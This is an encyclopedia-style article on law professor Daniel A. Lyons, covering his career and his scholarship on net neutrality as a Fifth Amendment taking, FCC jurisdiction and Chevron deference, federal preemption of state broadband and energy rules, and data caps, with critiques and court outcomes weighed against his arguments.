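# Daniel A. Lyons: law professor and technology policy scholar

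## Education, legal practice and appointments

Daniel A. Lyons is a professor at Boston College Law School in Newton, Massachusetts. He writes on telecommunications law, internet law and administrative law, which governs what government agencies may do and how they must do it. He is also a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that generally favors free markets. He is not the technology journalist Daniel Lyons, who has also written for *Forbes*, or the legal philosopher David Lyons of Boston University.

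Officials as well as scholars read Lyons's work. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates telephone, cable, broadcasting and, at times, internet access, repealed its rules on how broadband providers must treat internet traffic. Its order cited Lyons twice, according to *Saying Yes to Reins on Net Neutrality*, a profile in BC Law Magazine, which his employer publishes. Also in 2017, the European Commission's competition directorate cited him several times in a 183-page report on mobile plans that exempt chosen services from a customer's data cap, and summarized two of his articles at length. In March of that year, Senator Jeff Flake of Arizona entered Lyons's blog post on Supreme Court nominee Neil Gorsuch's technology record into the record of Gorsuch's confirmation hearing. Boston College Law School reported that Lyons was watching and had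 no warning. These examples show that his arguments reached policymakers, but they don't prove that he changed anyone's vote.

Journalists also consult him, on a wider range of subjects than his early articles covered. Recent items on his faculty page, Boston College Law School's *Daniel Lyons*, include comments to NPR on the sale of TikTok and an ABC 22 interview on whether the Supreme Court might end the monthly fee that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural and low-income customers. *The Boston Globe* has quoted him on artificial intelligence and what a recent court case means for parents, according to a Boston College Law School news roundup.

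### Harvard, the Ninth Circuit and Los Angeles

Lyons earned a bachelor's degree from Harvard College and a law degree (J.D.) from Harvard Law School, both magna cum laude. He clerked for Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and much of the West. Clerks research cases and help draft opinions, and a federal appeals clerkship is a common early step toward a teaching career.

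He also practiced law in Los Angeles, but his biographies differ on where he worked. Boston College Law School names only one firm, Munger, Tolles and Olson. Boston College's faculty expert page adds that his work there was in energy, telecommunications and administrative law. The Georgia Public Policy Foundation's biography, *Daniel Lyons*, doesn't mention that firm and instead lists "firms such as Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher" and a period as a consultant at Bain & Company.

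The two versions are compatible. A short résumé beside BC Law Magazine's profile lists both law firms and gives the location as Los Angeles. It doesn't mention Bain, so the Georgia foundation is the only source for the consulting job.

The order of his jobs is less certain. According to the Georgia foundation, Lyons "later clerked" for Judge Hall, which would put his work at Gibson, Dunn and at Bain before the clerkship. No biography specifies whether he worked at Munger, Tolles before or after it, but the law school presents that firm as his job before he joined the faculty. The most likely order is therefore Gibson, Dunn and Bain (in either order), the clerkship, Munger, Tolles, and then Boston College. This is an inference from the wording of short biographical notes, and it relies heavily on the word "later". None of the notes gives a year for his degrees, the clerkship or any of the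 jobs.

### Posts at Boston College and AEI

Lyons's ranks can be dated more firmly from 2010, because law professors print their rank at the foot of their articles. He was an assistant professor, normally the first rank in a permanent academic career, when he published *The Coming Fifth Amendment Challenge to Net Neutrality Regulation* in July 2010. He held the same rank when *Technology Convergence and Federalism*, his article on internet telephone service, appeared in April 2012. By the turn of 2016–17 he was an associate professor. The Benton Institute's *Daniel Lyons*, a collection of his commentaries, gives that rank with a piece advising the incoming administration on how to define broadband speed, and the law school used it again in its note on the Gorsuch hearing. He therefore became a full professor after March 2017, but the biographies do not give the year.

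Lyons was Associate Dean of Academic Affairs by December 2021, when he testified to Congress. The associate dean in that post runs a law school's teaching program under the dean. Lyons also has the title of Dean's Distinguished Scholar. His biographies don't include a start date for either position.

Lyons has been affiliated with AEI since at least the winter of 2018, when BC Law Magazine listed him as a visiting fellow. He has since become a nonresident senior fellow, which means he writes and speaks under the think tank's name while keeping his main job at the law school. The dates of his first appointment and his change in title are unknown.

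Most of what he writes for AEI is short blog posts on technology policy. The law school counts more than 150 of them. The Federalist Society's biography, which must be later, counts more than 250 and lists generative AI among the subjects. The law school still gave the lower figure in July 2026, so both numbers indicate only the rough scale. Even 150 is far more than a law professor could publish in journals over the same years, and someone who reads only his articles will miss most of his recent commentary.

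The July 2026 version of his faculty page lists him as professor, associate dean and Dean's Distinguished Scholar, and still as a nonresident senior fellow at AEI. This is the latest dated confirmation of all four positions.

The page also lists five courses: Property, Administrative Law, Internet Law, Telecommunications Law, and Intro to Administrative Practice. His early work on broadband started with property law. In his 2010 articles, he treated a cable or telephone network as private property and examined what the Constitution allows the government to do with it. He has won the law school's Emil Slizewski Faculty Excellence Award, and his articles have appeared in the *Emory Law Journal*, the *Wisconsin Law Review* and the *Notre Dame Law Review*, among others.

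### Agency proceedings and outside affiliations

Lyons has taken part in rulemakings at the FCC and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates privately owned electricity, gas and telephone companies in that state. In a rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, collects written comments from companies, advocates and the public, and then adopts, changes or drops the proposal. Some of this work was for clients. BC Law Magazine mentions it under his years in private practice, and the law school's 2017 note adds that he represented clients in federal and state litigation over regulatory questions. Neither identifies a client or a case, so it is unclear whether he once argued for the kind of company whose freedom he now defends.

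His closest other affiliation is with the Free State Foundation, a Maryland think tank skeptical of telecommunications regulation. It published his July 2010 paper in its series *Perspectives from FSF Scholars*, and by 2018 he sat on its board of academic advisors. The International Center for Law & Economics, which applies economics to regulation, has an author page for him, *Daniel Lyons*, with a biography that closely follows the law school's. The page is evidence that he has written for the center, but of little more. The same biography accompanies his work on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, whose page *Daniel Lyons* includes a January 2021 post on Ajit Pai's chairmanship of the FCC.

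Lyons's tie to the Federalist Society, a national network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, consists of appearances. He has spoken about TikTok, social media and administrative law to its student chapters in New Hampshire, in Vermont and at Boston College. He also discussed *Facebook v. Duguid*, a Supreme Court case about automated text messages, in recordings made before and after the 2021 decision. The society's speaker pages carry a disclaimer that a listing implies no endorsement or other relationship. The Regulatory Transparency Project's page *Daniel Lyons* carries much the same disclaimer and lists one contribution, a podcast panel about the net neutrality case *Mozilla v. FCC*.

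Like Lyons, these organizations tend to favor markets over new regulation. Their shared outlook is useful context for reading his work, but it doesn't show whether he is right. He treats his opponents' affiliations similarly. When BC Law Magazine raised the theory that net neutrality groups serve the content companies that stand to gain from the rules, he declined to adopt it. "I like to take people at their word," he said, and attributed the disagreement to the groups' distrust of broadband providers.

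### The law he writes about

The FCC takes its powers from the Communications Act of 1934, and for most of the twentieth century the law treated each kind of network separately. Telephone companies came under Title II of the Act as common carriers, which must serve all customers on nondiscriminatory terms. Cable television eventually got its own title, Title VI. Regulators kept the two firmly apart, as Lyons (2010) describes in *Virtual Takings*. From 1970 the FCC barred most companies from owning both kinds of network, and in 1984 Congress generally prohibited local telephone companies from selling video over their lines. Most of those companies held exclusive franchises from their states, which regulated their rates in return.

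Congress set out to break this up with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The act repealed the ban on video over telephone lines. It also ended the states' protection of local telephone monopolies by overriding state and local laws that prohibited any company from offering telecommunications service, or had that effect. Lyons went on to write repeatedly about how far preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, should go. In *Technology Convergence and Federalism*, a 2010 article that shares its main title with the 2012 one, he pointed out that the boundary between federal and state power still depended on the type of service, even though telephone and cable companies by then sold the same bundle of voice, video and internet.

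Competition between the telephone and cable industries grew slowly at first. Copper telephone wires could not carry good video, and cable companies had only about two million telephone customers by 2002. Internet access increased the competition, although Congress had treated it in 1996 as "almost an afterthought", in Lyons's phrase. Early users dialed a local number over an ordinary telephone line. Cable companies then began to sell much faster connections over their coaxial lines, and telephone companies responded with DSL, which separates data from voice traffic on the same copper wire.

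Broadband then had to fall into one of two legal categories. A "telecommunications service" sells the public transmission between points the customer chooses, without altering the customer's information. An "information service" offers the ability to store, process or retrieve information via telecommunications, such as email or web hosting. Internet access has some features of both. If it is a telecommunications service, the broadband provider is a common carrier subject to Title II, but if it is an information service, the provider falls within Title I, where the FCC has much less authority.

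Net neutrality, the rule that broadband providers may not block or discriminate against lawful internet content, has depended for most of its history on whether the FCC regulates broadband under Title II of the Communications Act. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out the FCC's first attempt to police how Comcast managed traffic on its network, and told the agency to act only on authority that Congress had delegated to it. The FCC responded by asking for public comment on whether to move broadband into Title II. Lyons published his Free State Foundation paper that July, before the FCC decided, and argued that the Constitution was an obstacle to the move.

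## Net neutrality, property rights and the power of the FCC

The July 2010 paper was a short version of *Virtual Takings*, an article for volume 86 of the *Notre Dame Law Review*. Lyons drafted the article earlier that year, when the FCC still planned to regulate broadband under Title I. The property argument is the same in both.

### What the FCC proposed in 2009

In 2005 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's decision to classify cable broadband as an information service, and the agency then classified telephone companies' broadband the same way. It also issued a nonbinding policy statement declaring that consumers were entitled to reach lawful content, run applications and attach harmless devices of their choice, and to have competition among providers.

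Two incidents added to the pressure for binding rules. Madison River, a small rural telephone company, had blocked internet calls that competed with its own phone service, and promised the FCC in 2005 to stop. Comcast then secretly slowed file-sharing traffic by sending forged requests to end transfers, which appeared to come from a customer's computer. The FCC ordered Comcast to stop in 2008, and the appeals court threw out that order in 2010.

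The FCC's proposal of October 2009 would have turned the four principles into binding duties and added two more. The new duties would have required providers to disclose how they managed traffic and barred them from discriminating among lawful content or charging a website for faster delivery to subscribers. Providers could still have charged subscribers more for higher speeds, so Lyons's constitutional argument concerns their dealings with content companies such as Google, not what households pay.

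### A virtual easement

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation. Since 1922 the Supreme Court has held that a regulation can "take" property even if the owner keeps the title. Courts usually decide such cases by weighing several factors, and the government usually wins.

*Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982) is an exception to that balancing. New York had required landlords to let cable companies install equipment on their buildings for a nominal fee. Teleprompter put a small box on Loretto's roof and ran a cable down the front of the building. The Court held that a permanent physical occupation authorized by the government is always a taking, no matter how small the space or how useful the purpose.

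Lyons argued that net neutrality would do the same to a broadband network. The network is private property, and an owner's most basic right is to keep others out. The rules would give every content company a continuing right to send data across the network without paying or getting the owner's consent. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court had reasoned that a public right to walk back and forth across a beachfront lot counts as permanent occupation, even though no individual walker stays. Lyons concluded that content companies would receive a "virtual easement". An easement is a right to use someone else's land for a limited purpose, such as passage.

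A cable company that sells broadband might also rent films over the internet. If its line into a neighborhood can carry 1,000 megabits per second, a rival's films might use 400 of them on a Friday evening. Without the rules, the company could refuse the films, slow them down or charge the rival for delivery. Under the rules, it must carry them free and cannot put its own films first. In Lyons's view, this gives the rival a right of way over the line. The result would be the same if the films used only 4 megabits, because the *Loretto* Court held that the size of the occupied space does not matter.

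The hardest step in Lyons's argument is treating a signal as a physical occupation of property. He pointed out that courts had already applied *Loretto* beyond land and buildings, to Richard Nixon's presidential papers and to utility poles on which cable companies had a legal right to hang their wires. He added that data transmission is a physical event, in which electrons move through limited space inside a wire. This does little to support his argument, because by his own description fiber-optic cable carries beams of light, and in any network the provider's own equipment generates the signal on the last stretch to the home. Scarce capacity is a stronger basis for the claim, since a line full of one company's films cannot carry another's.

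A recent decision, *Cablevision v. FCC* (2009), also went against him. A federal appeals court in New York held that forcing a cable company to carry a local television station was not a physical occupation of the company's equipment. Lyons called the reasoning a bare assertion and cited more sympathetic judges, including one who had dissented in an earlier cable case. But a dissent carries much less weight than a holding, and *Cablevision* was the closest precedent he had.

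### Common carriers, hotels and Costco

Many laws require businesses to serve people they might prefer to turn away, and courts generally uphold these laws. A regulation takes no property if the owner never had the right in question, so Lyons had to explain why net neutrality was different from the duties of a common carrier.

He relied on a test from the federal appeals court in Washington. A business is a common carrier under this test if it offers its capacity to everyone indiscriminately, or if the public interest requires that status, which usually means that the business has market power. Lyons argued that broadband providers reserved the right to bargain individually with content companies, and that the FCC had repeatedly found the market competitive. The law professor Susan Crawford had argued that common carrier duties historically rested on a special relationship between the state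 and services essential to society, rather than on market power. Lyons replied that this would not distinguish communications from flour or salt, a difficulty Crawford had acknowledged.

His second answer applies however competitive the market is. Even a common carrier may charge more for better service, as the Postal Service does for priority mail, if it offers similar customers the same terms. The proposed rules would have banned paid priority altogether.

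Lyons treated public accommodations laws, such as the ban on racial discrimination by hotels, as protection for customers whom the owner has invited in, whereas net neutrality protects suppliers. He compared net neutrality to a law that would make Costco stock every vendor's goods, forbid it to charge for shelf space and stop it from favoring its own brand. The comparison leaves out that a film crosses the cable company's line only after a subscriber has asked for it, whereas Costco stocks its shelves before customers arrive.

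### The weaker claim, and the advice to ask Congress

If a court refused to apply *Loretto*, broadband providers could fall back on the ordinary balancing test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which has three factors. Lyons was candid about their chances:

- **Investment-backed expectations.** Providers had spent billions of dollars on their networks while regulation was light. But they worked in a heavily regulated industry and had known since 2005 that rules might come.
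- **Economic impact.** Providers were mostly not blocking traffic or selling priority. The cable company in the example would lose the option of charging its rival, and little current income.
- **Character of the government action.** The rules intruded on the right to exclude, but they also served a public purpose.

Lyons concluded that providers would face "an uphill battle" on this claim.

Lyons argued that the FCC should get explicit approval from Congress instead of "continuing to freelance at the periphery of its regulatory authority". This advice did not depend on a takings claim succeeding. Courts try to avoid reading a statute in a way that raises a serious constitutional question unless Congress has clearly asked for that result. They have further reason for caution with takings because only Congress can appropriate the money for compensation. In *Bell Atlantic v. FCC* (1994), the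 Washington appeals court struck down an FCC rule that gave competitors access to telephone companies' facilities because Congress had not expressly authorized it, without deciding whether the rule was a taking. In the July paper, Lyons added that elected representatives would have to answer for the choice, while the five FCC commissioners are largely insulated from politics.

This is the strongest part of the article because a judge only has to find the takings question serious, which is much easier than finding that a data stream is like a box on a roof.

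### Critics, courts and *Cedar Point*

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank opposed to net neutrality, soon published *Give & Take*, which endorsed the argument and warned of large compensation payments from the Treasury. The technology blog Techdirt also opposed government-mandated net neutrality, but its August 2010 post *No, The Fifth Amendment Does Not Complicate Net Neutrality* rejected the argument. The post argued that content companies do not invade anyone's network, because they put material on the open internet and it reaches a provider's lines only when that provider's paying customers request it. It added that a company that wants to exclude the internet can decline to sell internet access.

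That objection challenges the core of the easement theory. Techdirt's other points are less damaging. It argued that the networks are not really private because they rely on public rights of way and subsidies, but utility poles also commonly stand on other people's land, and a court had still found a taking of those. It also suggested that Lyons's reasoning would rule out taxes and speed limits, but neither gives a stranger the right to use the owner's property, and Lyons's argument relied on such a right.

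The FCC adopted its rules in December 2010 and kept broadband in Title I. Providers had to disclose their practices and could not block lawful content, and fixed-network providers could not discriminate unreasonably. Verizon sued and cited Lyons's article. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, told the court that the rules gave content companies "a permanent easement" over the networks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also alleged a physical taking in *Verizon v. FCC*, a summary of its arguments in the case.

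In January 2014 the appeals court in Washington struck down all of the FCC's rules except the disclosure rule, without ruling on the takings claim. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Net Neutrality* (2015), the court did so because the FCC had imposed common carrier duties on what it still classified as an information service.

In 2015 the FCC moved broadband into Title II and banned blocking, throttling (deliberately slowing traffic) and paid priority. This time the FCC answered the takings argument at length. It said that nobody would install equipment on a provider's property, and that courts had repeatedly declined to treat the passage of signals as occupation. Providers had voluntarily opened their networks by selling access to substantially all of the internet. Subscribers already paid providers for carrying the traffic, and the FCC did not plan to set those prices in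 advance.

The last two points are hard for Lyons to overcome. In *FCC v. Florida Power* (1987), the Supreme Court found no physical taking where utilities had voluntarily let cable companies use their poles. The cable company in the example cannot charge its rival but can still try to raise the price of broadband, which makes an uncompensated loss hard to prove. The FCC had a weaker reply to his point about priority mail. It said it was only recognizing a common carrier service that providers already offered, but the ban on paid priority went beyond the traditional restrictions on common carriers.

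A divided panel of the Washington appeals court upheld the 2015 order the next year, accepting the FCC's finding that broadband met the statutory definition of a telecommunications service, according to Justia's *United States Telecom Assoc. v. FCC* (2016). The panel did not rule on takings either, and no appeals court that reviewed the federal rules has decided whether Lyons was right on that question.

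The Supreme Court has since become more protective of the right to exclude. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it held that a California rule letting union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a taking in itself, even though the access was intermittent. The Court listed government-authorized invasions "by plane, boat, cable, or beachcomber" as physical takings. The decision helps Lyons answer the objection that data only passes through a network. But the cable in that list was a wire fixed to a building, and the Court distinguished businesses that are generally open to the public from property that is closed to it. A broadband provider that sells access to the whole internet looks more like the open business, so Techdirt's objection still applies.

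### How much discrimination the old law allowed

In his next major article on the subject, *Net Neutrality and Nondiscrimination Norms in Telecommunications* (54 *Arizona Law Review* 1029, 2012), Lyons set aside constitutional arguments and compared the 2010 rules with Section 202 of the Communications Act, which has barred "unreasonable discrimination" by telephone companies since 1934. He conceded that some nondiscrimination duty for broadband was "probably appropriate", but objected that the FCC had borrowed the old phrase and given it a much stricter meaning.

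Under Section 202, a customer must first show that two services are alike and that the company treated customers differently. Lyons (2011), in *Net Neutrality*, a shorter piece for a bar association newsletter, quoted a court's summary of the first requirement, that "an apple does not have to be priced the same as an orange." The company can then defend the difference in treatment as reasonable, for instance because one customer costs more to serve.

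Applied to broadband, this test would still bar a provider from blocking a website because it disliked the content. It would allow some targeted slowing of heavy traffic during congestion, but not Comcast's practice, which also slowed traffic at times and places without congestion. The largest difference is that the test would allow paid priority. The cable company could sell its rival guaranteed delivery, as long as it offered other video services the same terms. Lyons illustrated the benefit with four packets that reach a bottleneck together: an email, a web page, part of a film and part of a remote medical consultation. A short delay hardly matters to the first two but could disrupt the others. If priority has a price, the senders who need it will identify themselves by paying, so the provider doesn't have to inspect or rank everyone's traffic.

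Lyons would even let providers without market power sign exclusive deals, because dissatisfied customers could leave. This argument depends on competition, and he reported thin evidence of it. By the FCC's figures, 82 percent of Americans could choose between at least two fixed broadband providers, but most of them had only two, usually the telephone company and the cable company, and cable was often much faster. Lyons acknowledged that economists disagree about whether two firms compete enough, and because of that uncertainty he favored punishing proven abuses case by case. A supporter of the rules could argue that the uncertainty justifies acting earlier, because a small video company might not survive long enough to win its case.

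### Who decides how far the FCC's power goes

Both lines of argument raise the question of who decides what the FCC may regulate. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, established in 1984, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Tethering the administrative state* (*Journal of Corporation Law*, volume 36, page 823), Lyons (2011) argued that courts should not defer in this way in disputes over the FCC's own jurisdiction. He drew on the agency's history of regulating cable, telephone and broadband. His reasons included the intent of Congress, the limits on how much power it may delegate, and the political accountability of independent agencies. He favored the older *Skidmore* standard for these disputes, under which an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades the judge.

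In the 2012 article, Lyons accepted that *Chevron* let the FCC define a vague term such as "unreasonable discrimination". He wanted judges to decide independently only whether the agency had power over the subject at all.

The Supreme Court took up that distinction in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), a dispute over FCC deadlines for local decisions on wireless towers. Lyons joined the Cato Institute and six other professors in a brief against the agency. The Court ruled for the FCC, holding that agencies also receive deference on the scope of their jurisdiction, as Grossman recounts in *City of Arlington v. FCC*. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, called the line between jurisdictional and other questions "a mirage". Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices dissented, arguing that a court must first decide for itself whether Congress gave the agency authority over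 the question.

Lyons continued the argument in shorter commentary on the 2015 order, saying that the FCC's attempts to "manufacture jurisdiction in Congressional silence ring hollow" and seeing signs that the justices were losing patience with *Chevron*. After the 2016 election, Lyons argued that the decisive moment for net neutrality had been FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler's rejection of a congressional compromise that would have protected the policy from later reversal. The FCC repealed the 2015 rules in December 2017 and restored Title II regulation in April 2024.

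Two months later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. The Federalist Society's *The Curtain Falls on Chevron* quotes the statute at issue, the Administrative Procedure Act, which directs courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". Lyons got the independent review of jurisdiction he had sought in 2011, but the Court did not revive the distinction that Scalia had rejected. It also ended mandatory deference on ordinary statutory terms, including those Lyons had been willing to leave to the FCC.

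On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the FCC's 2024 net neutrality rules. The judges interpreted the Communications Act without deferring to the FCC and held that broadband providers offer an information service, so the agency could not regulate them under Title II. The court based its decision on the statute and did not rely on the Takings Clause.

The Sixth Circuit's decision also went further than Lyons had expected. In 2012 he noted that the Supreme Court's 2005 ruling suggested the FCC could reclassify broadband. Under the Sixth Circuit's reading it cannot, so a new federal rule based on Title II would need an act of Congress. Several states, however, have their own net neutrality laws.

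## Broadband pricing, subsidies and the role of the states

In 2010, Lyons took up the question of which level of government should regulate a communications network, and the state net neutrality laws later revived it. He would leave the states little control over how broadband providers run their networks, though he defends state electricity regulators.

### Dividing the work by what each regulator knows

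Lyons (2019), in *State Net Neutrality*, traced the old division of power between the FCC and the states to the telephone traffic of the 1930s, when 98 percent of calls stayed within one state. Congress gave the FCC authority over interstate calls and left the rest to state commissions. That division works only if regulators can tell the two apart, which is difficult when a cell phone can cross a state border during a call and a website may send parts of a page from servers in several states.

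In *Technology Convergence and Federalism*, a 2010 article in the *University of Michigan Journal of Law Reform*, Lyons pointed out that cable and satellite television faced different rules largely through historical accident, although viewers treat them as near-perfect substitutes. He asked Congress to divide authority between federal and state regulators according to what each does well, regardless of the type of network. Federal regulators would handle economic questions such as prices, where one state's rule can raise costs in another, and states would handle questions that depend on local knowledge.

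He proposed a hybrid system for consumer protection, in which states would bring local problems to the FCC and the FCC would decide how to handle them. His examples of local knowledge included a California rule requiring phone companies to offer customer service in several languages.

His 2012 follow-up applied the idea to internet telephone service, which then reached nearly a third of American households with a landline. Lyons warned that if states could regulate it, a nationwide company might have to satisfy fifty sets of rules before selling anything.

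### State net neutrality laws

After the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in December 2017, six governors ordered state agencies to buy internet access only from providers that observed net neutrality. California, Oregon, Vermont and Washington passed statutes. California's, the strictest, went further than the FCC's 2015 rules by restricting zero-rating (exempting chosen services from a data cap) and barring providers from charging content companies to deliver traffic to subscribers.

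The FCC had tried to prevent this in its repeal order, which expressly preempted state rules that would restore what it had abolished. Lyons opposed the state laws, but he conceded in the 2019 article that the preemption clause was weak. The FCC had given up most of its claimed authority over broadband, and under the 2010 Comcast ruling a general policy statement could not replace that authority.

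He found conflict preemption more persuasive. Under that doctrine, a state law gives way if it frustrates a federal objective, even if no federal rule mentions state law. He drew an analogy to *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). The Department of Transportation had required airbags or other automatic restraints in some new cars but not all, partly because it feared a public backlash. The Supreme Court held that an injured driver could not use state law to impose, in effect, a duty to install airbags. Lyons argued that the FCC had likewise deliberately chosen to require disclosure but impose few other rules, and that states could not upset that balance.

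Lyons also did not think the state's power as a customer would save most of the governors' orders. A state may set terms for the service it buys, but Montana, New Jersey and Rhode Island demanded neutral treatment for every consumer in the state, which he considered disguised regulation. He expected New York's order to survive because it seemed to cover only the state's own service.

The D.C. Circuit decided *Mozilla v. FCC* on October 1, 2019. It upheld the FCC's repeal of its net neutrality rules but struck down the clause expressly preempting state rules, as the Free State Foundation's *Flashback* (2019) reported. Lyons had judged that clause correctly. On October 4, he published a paper on conflict preemption after the ruling, according to the Free State Foundation's *Prof. Lyons Returns* (2019).

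The next major ruling on conflict preemption went against Lyons's position. In January 2022 the Ninth Circuit allowed California to enforce its net neutrality law. The court reasoned that the FCC had given up the authority to impose such rules when it classified broadband as an information service, and that an agency without authority to regulate cannot preempt the states. The comparison with *Geier* is weak on this point because the Department of Transportation could have required airbags in every car and chose not to, whereas the FCC had said it lacked most of the relevant power.

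Earlier cases had favored Lyons's view. The Eighth Circuit held in 2007 and again in 2018 that state regulation of an information service conflicts with a federal policy of nonregulation. The Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services* describes *Mozilla* as unsettling that approach. In *Internet Federalism*, Narechania and Stallman cite Lyons among several scholars who take a broad view of federal preemption online.

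Lyons warned in *Network neutrality and the return of state regulators*, a commentary written after the 2014 decision in Verizon's case, that treating broadband as a Title II service might justify a larger role for the states. But in California, the opposite classification allowed the state to regulate. The Sixth Circuit's 2025 decision, which keeps broadband out of Title II, strengthens the states' position if other courts follow the Ninth Circuit.

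Lyons's second legal objection was based on the dormant Commerce Clause, an implied limit on the states that courts find in the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce to Congress. Under this doctrine, a state law that treats everyone alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Lyons argued that a provider would have to run its whole network by the strictest state's rules or split the network up. Even identical statutes could be applied differently, because regulators might disagree about what counts as "reasonable network management".

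He called this argument "colorable", which to lawyers means plausible but far from certain. *California's Net Neutrality Law Is Unconstitutional* (RealClearMarkets, 2022) made a Commerce Clause argument with much more confidence. That argument became harder to win after *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

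He also argued, independently of these cases, that a national network spreads its fixed costs over more customers and that a state regulator has little reason to care about savings lost in other states. As evidence, he cited the economist Thomas Hazlett's finding that wireless prices per minute fell 80 percent in the decade after Congress stopped states from regulating them in 1993. Wireless technology also improved a great deal in that decade, so comparing prices before and after cannot show how much of the fall came from preemption.

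By 2019 Lyons accepted a somewhat larger role for the states than he had in 2010. He agreed that they could enforce consumer protection rules, including disclosure requirements, alongside the FCC, provided they did not use these rules to regulate prices indirectly. He also praised Vermont's program to find and subsidize areas with poor service, a task that benefits from local knowledge.

### Why electricity is different

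Electricity law has a similar history. In the 1930s Congress gave a federal commission authority over the interstate transmission and wholesale sale of power, and left local distribution to the states. Lyons (2014) explained in *Federalism and the Rise of Renewable Energy* that wind and solar power strain that division. The best sites are often in the prairie states and the Southwest, far from the cities that need the electricity, so more of it has to cross state lines. Some reformers wanted the federal government to displace the states from their traditional role as the industry's main regulators, but Lyons wanted to preserve that role.

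Four years later, in *Protecting States in the New World of Energy Federalism*, Lyons (2018) welcomed the Supreme Court's move away from separate federal and state spheres toward concurrent jurisdiction, in which both governments may act on the same market. He called the shift "long overdue" because regional electricity markets had replaced the old local utility. He also saw a danger for the states, because more disputes would be settled through politics, where federal officials have the advantage, and fewer in court. Lyons therefore proposed procedural reforms to strengthen the states' position in negotiations, and described the states as vital sources of "local knowledge, experimentation, and expertise".

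The two positions rest on similar reasoning. The 2019 net neutrality article takes its account of uniformity, spillovers and local knowledge largely from the 2014 energy article. A wind farm or transmission line affects specific land and neighbors, so a state commission may know things about it that federal regulators don't. There are few obvious local facts of this kind that would bear on how a router in Vermont should handle video traffic.

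Lyons's test fits his views less well when it comes to spillovers between states. Power grids are also interstate networks with large fixed costs, and one state's refusal to approve a line can raise prices in a neighboring state. Lyons treated these spillovers as nearly decisive for broadband, but as something governments can negotiate for electricity. Someone who shares his test could reasonably give the states less power over electricity than he does, or more over broadband. Still, the energy articles are evidence against the suspicion that he simply favors federal authority whenever the federal government regulates less.

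### The case for data caps

Lyons (2012) turned to retail prices in *The Impact of Data Caps and Other Forms of Usage-Based Pricing*, a working paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. He addressed consumer groups' fears that such plans would raise prices and protect cable television. He developed his argument in the *Federal Communications Law Journal* the next year.

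Lyons started with how unequally people use the internet, even though under a flat rate they all pay the same. In *Internet Policy's Next Frontier*, Lyons (2013) reported that the heaviest 1 percent of users accounted for 12.8 percent of downloads on North American fixed networks in 2012, while the lighter half of customers accounted for about 5 percent of traffic.

Suppose a small network with ten customers costs $600 a month to build and run. Nine customers use 20 gigabytes each and the tenth uses 300. The provider can charge everyone $60, or it can charge $50 for the first 100 gigabytes and 50 cents for each gigabyte after that.

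| Customer | Monthly use | Bill at a flat rate | Bill with a data cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine light users | 20 GB | $60 | $50 |
| One heavy user | 300 GB | $60 | $150 |
| Provider's total revenue | | $600 | $600 |

At the flat rate, a light user pays $3 per gigabyte and a heavy user pays 20 cents, which Lyons called a subsidy from light users to heavy ones. With the cap, the heavy user covers more of the shared cost, and a household that would pay $55 but not $60 can subscribe. That matters for his argument because people without broadband were poorer on average, and in an FCC survey they named cost as the main barrier.

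Critics replied that heavy users do not cause the extra cost. Netflix put the cost of delivering one more gigabyte at less than a cent. Lyons largely accepted the point for uncongested networks but thought it missed the problem, since a price of one cent per gigabyte would never pay for the network and somebody would still have to cover the $600. He compared broadband to an airline that charges a business traveler $1,000 and a student $500 for neighboring seats. Economists call this Ramsey pricing, in which a company recovers its fixed costs mainly from the customers least likely to leave when the price goes up.

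This is a good answer to the claim that caps have no economic justification, but it doesn't guarantee that light users will pay less. The provider in the example could keep the basic price at $60 and add the overage charge. Lyons reported evidence of both outcomes. When AT&T dropped its $30 unlimited smartphone plan in 2010, it offered 200 megabytes for $15, enough for 65 percent of its customers. When Verizon Wireless dropped its unlimited plan a year later, its cheapest new plan cost $30, the same as the old unlimited one. A study of more than 25,000 plans in several countries found that home broadband with a cap cost about $164 a year less than similar unlimited service.

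His congestion argument is weaker, at least for home broadband. Lyons acknowledged that many analysts saw little congestion there, and in FCC tests fixed providers delivered 96 percent of their advertised speeds at peak times. Mobile networks were much more crowded. A monthly cap also targets congestion poorly, because it counts a gigabyte downloaded at 4 a.m. the same as one downloaded at 9 p.m.

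Many people also dislike metered pricing. In the late 1990s, AT&T's dial-up customers typically switched to a $19.95 unlimited plan once their metered bills reached $11 or $12. Lyons thought a cap set well above average use would spare most households the worry of metered charges.

### Online video and market power

Consumer groups had the more serious objection that cable companies also sell television, and a cap makes it more expensive to replace cable with streaming. Lyons calculated that a customer would need to watch about 130 hours of high-definition Netflix a month, or two films a day, to reach the 300-gigabyte limit that Comcast was testing. That is a lot for one person who also has cable, but a family that cancels cable and streams five hours a day would use about 345 gigabytes. The cap would therefore charge families like this one, whom a cable company has most reason to discourage,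 without affecting the average customer.

Lyons did not deny that a provider could use caps this way. He wanted regulators to step in only when a company with market power used it to harm consumers, and he said critics had not shown this. He added that a monopolist could exploit its customers just as well by raising a flat rate. That is true of profits in general, but it doesn't address the point about video, because a higher flat rate costs cable viewers and streamers the same amount, whereas an overage charge falls mostly on streamers. Much therefore depends on whether customers can switch providers, and by Lyons's own account of the market in 2012, most had only two fixed providers available.

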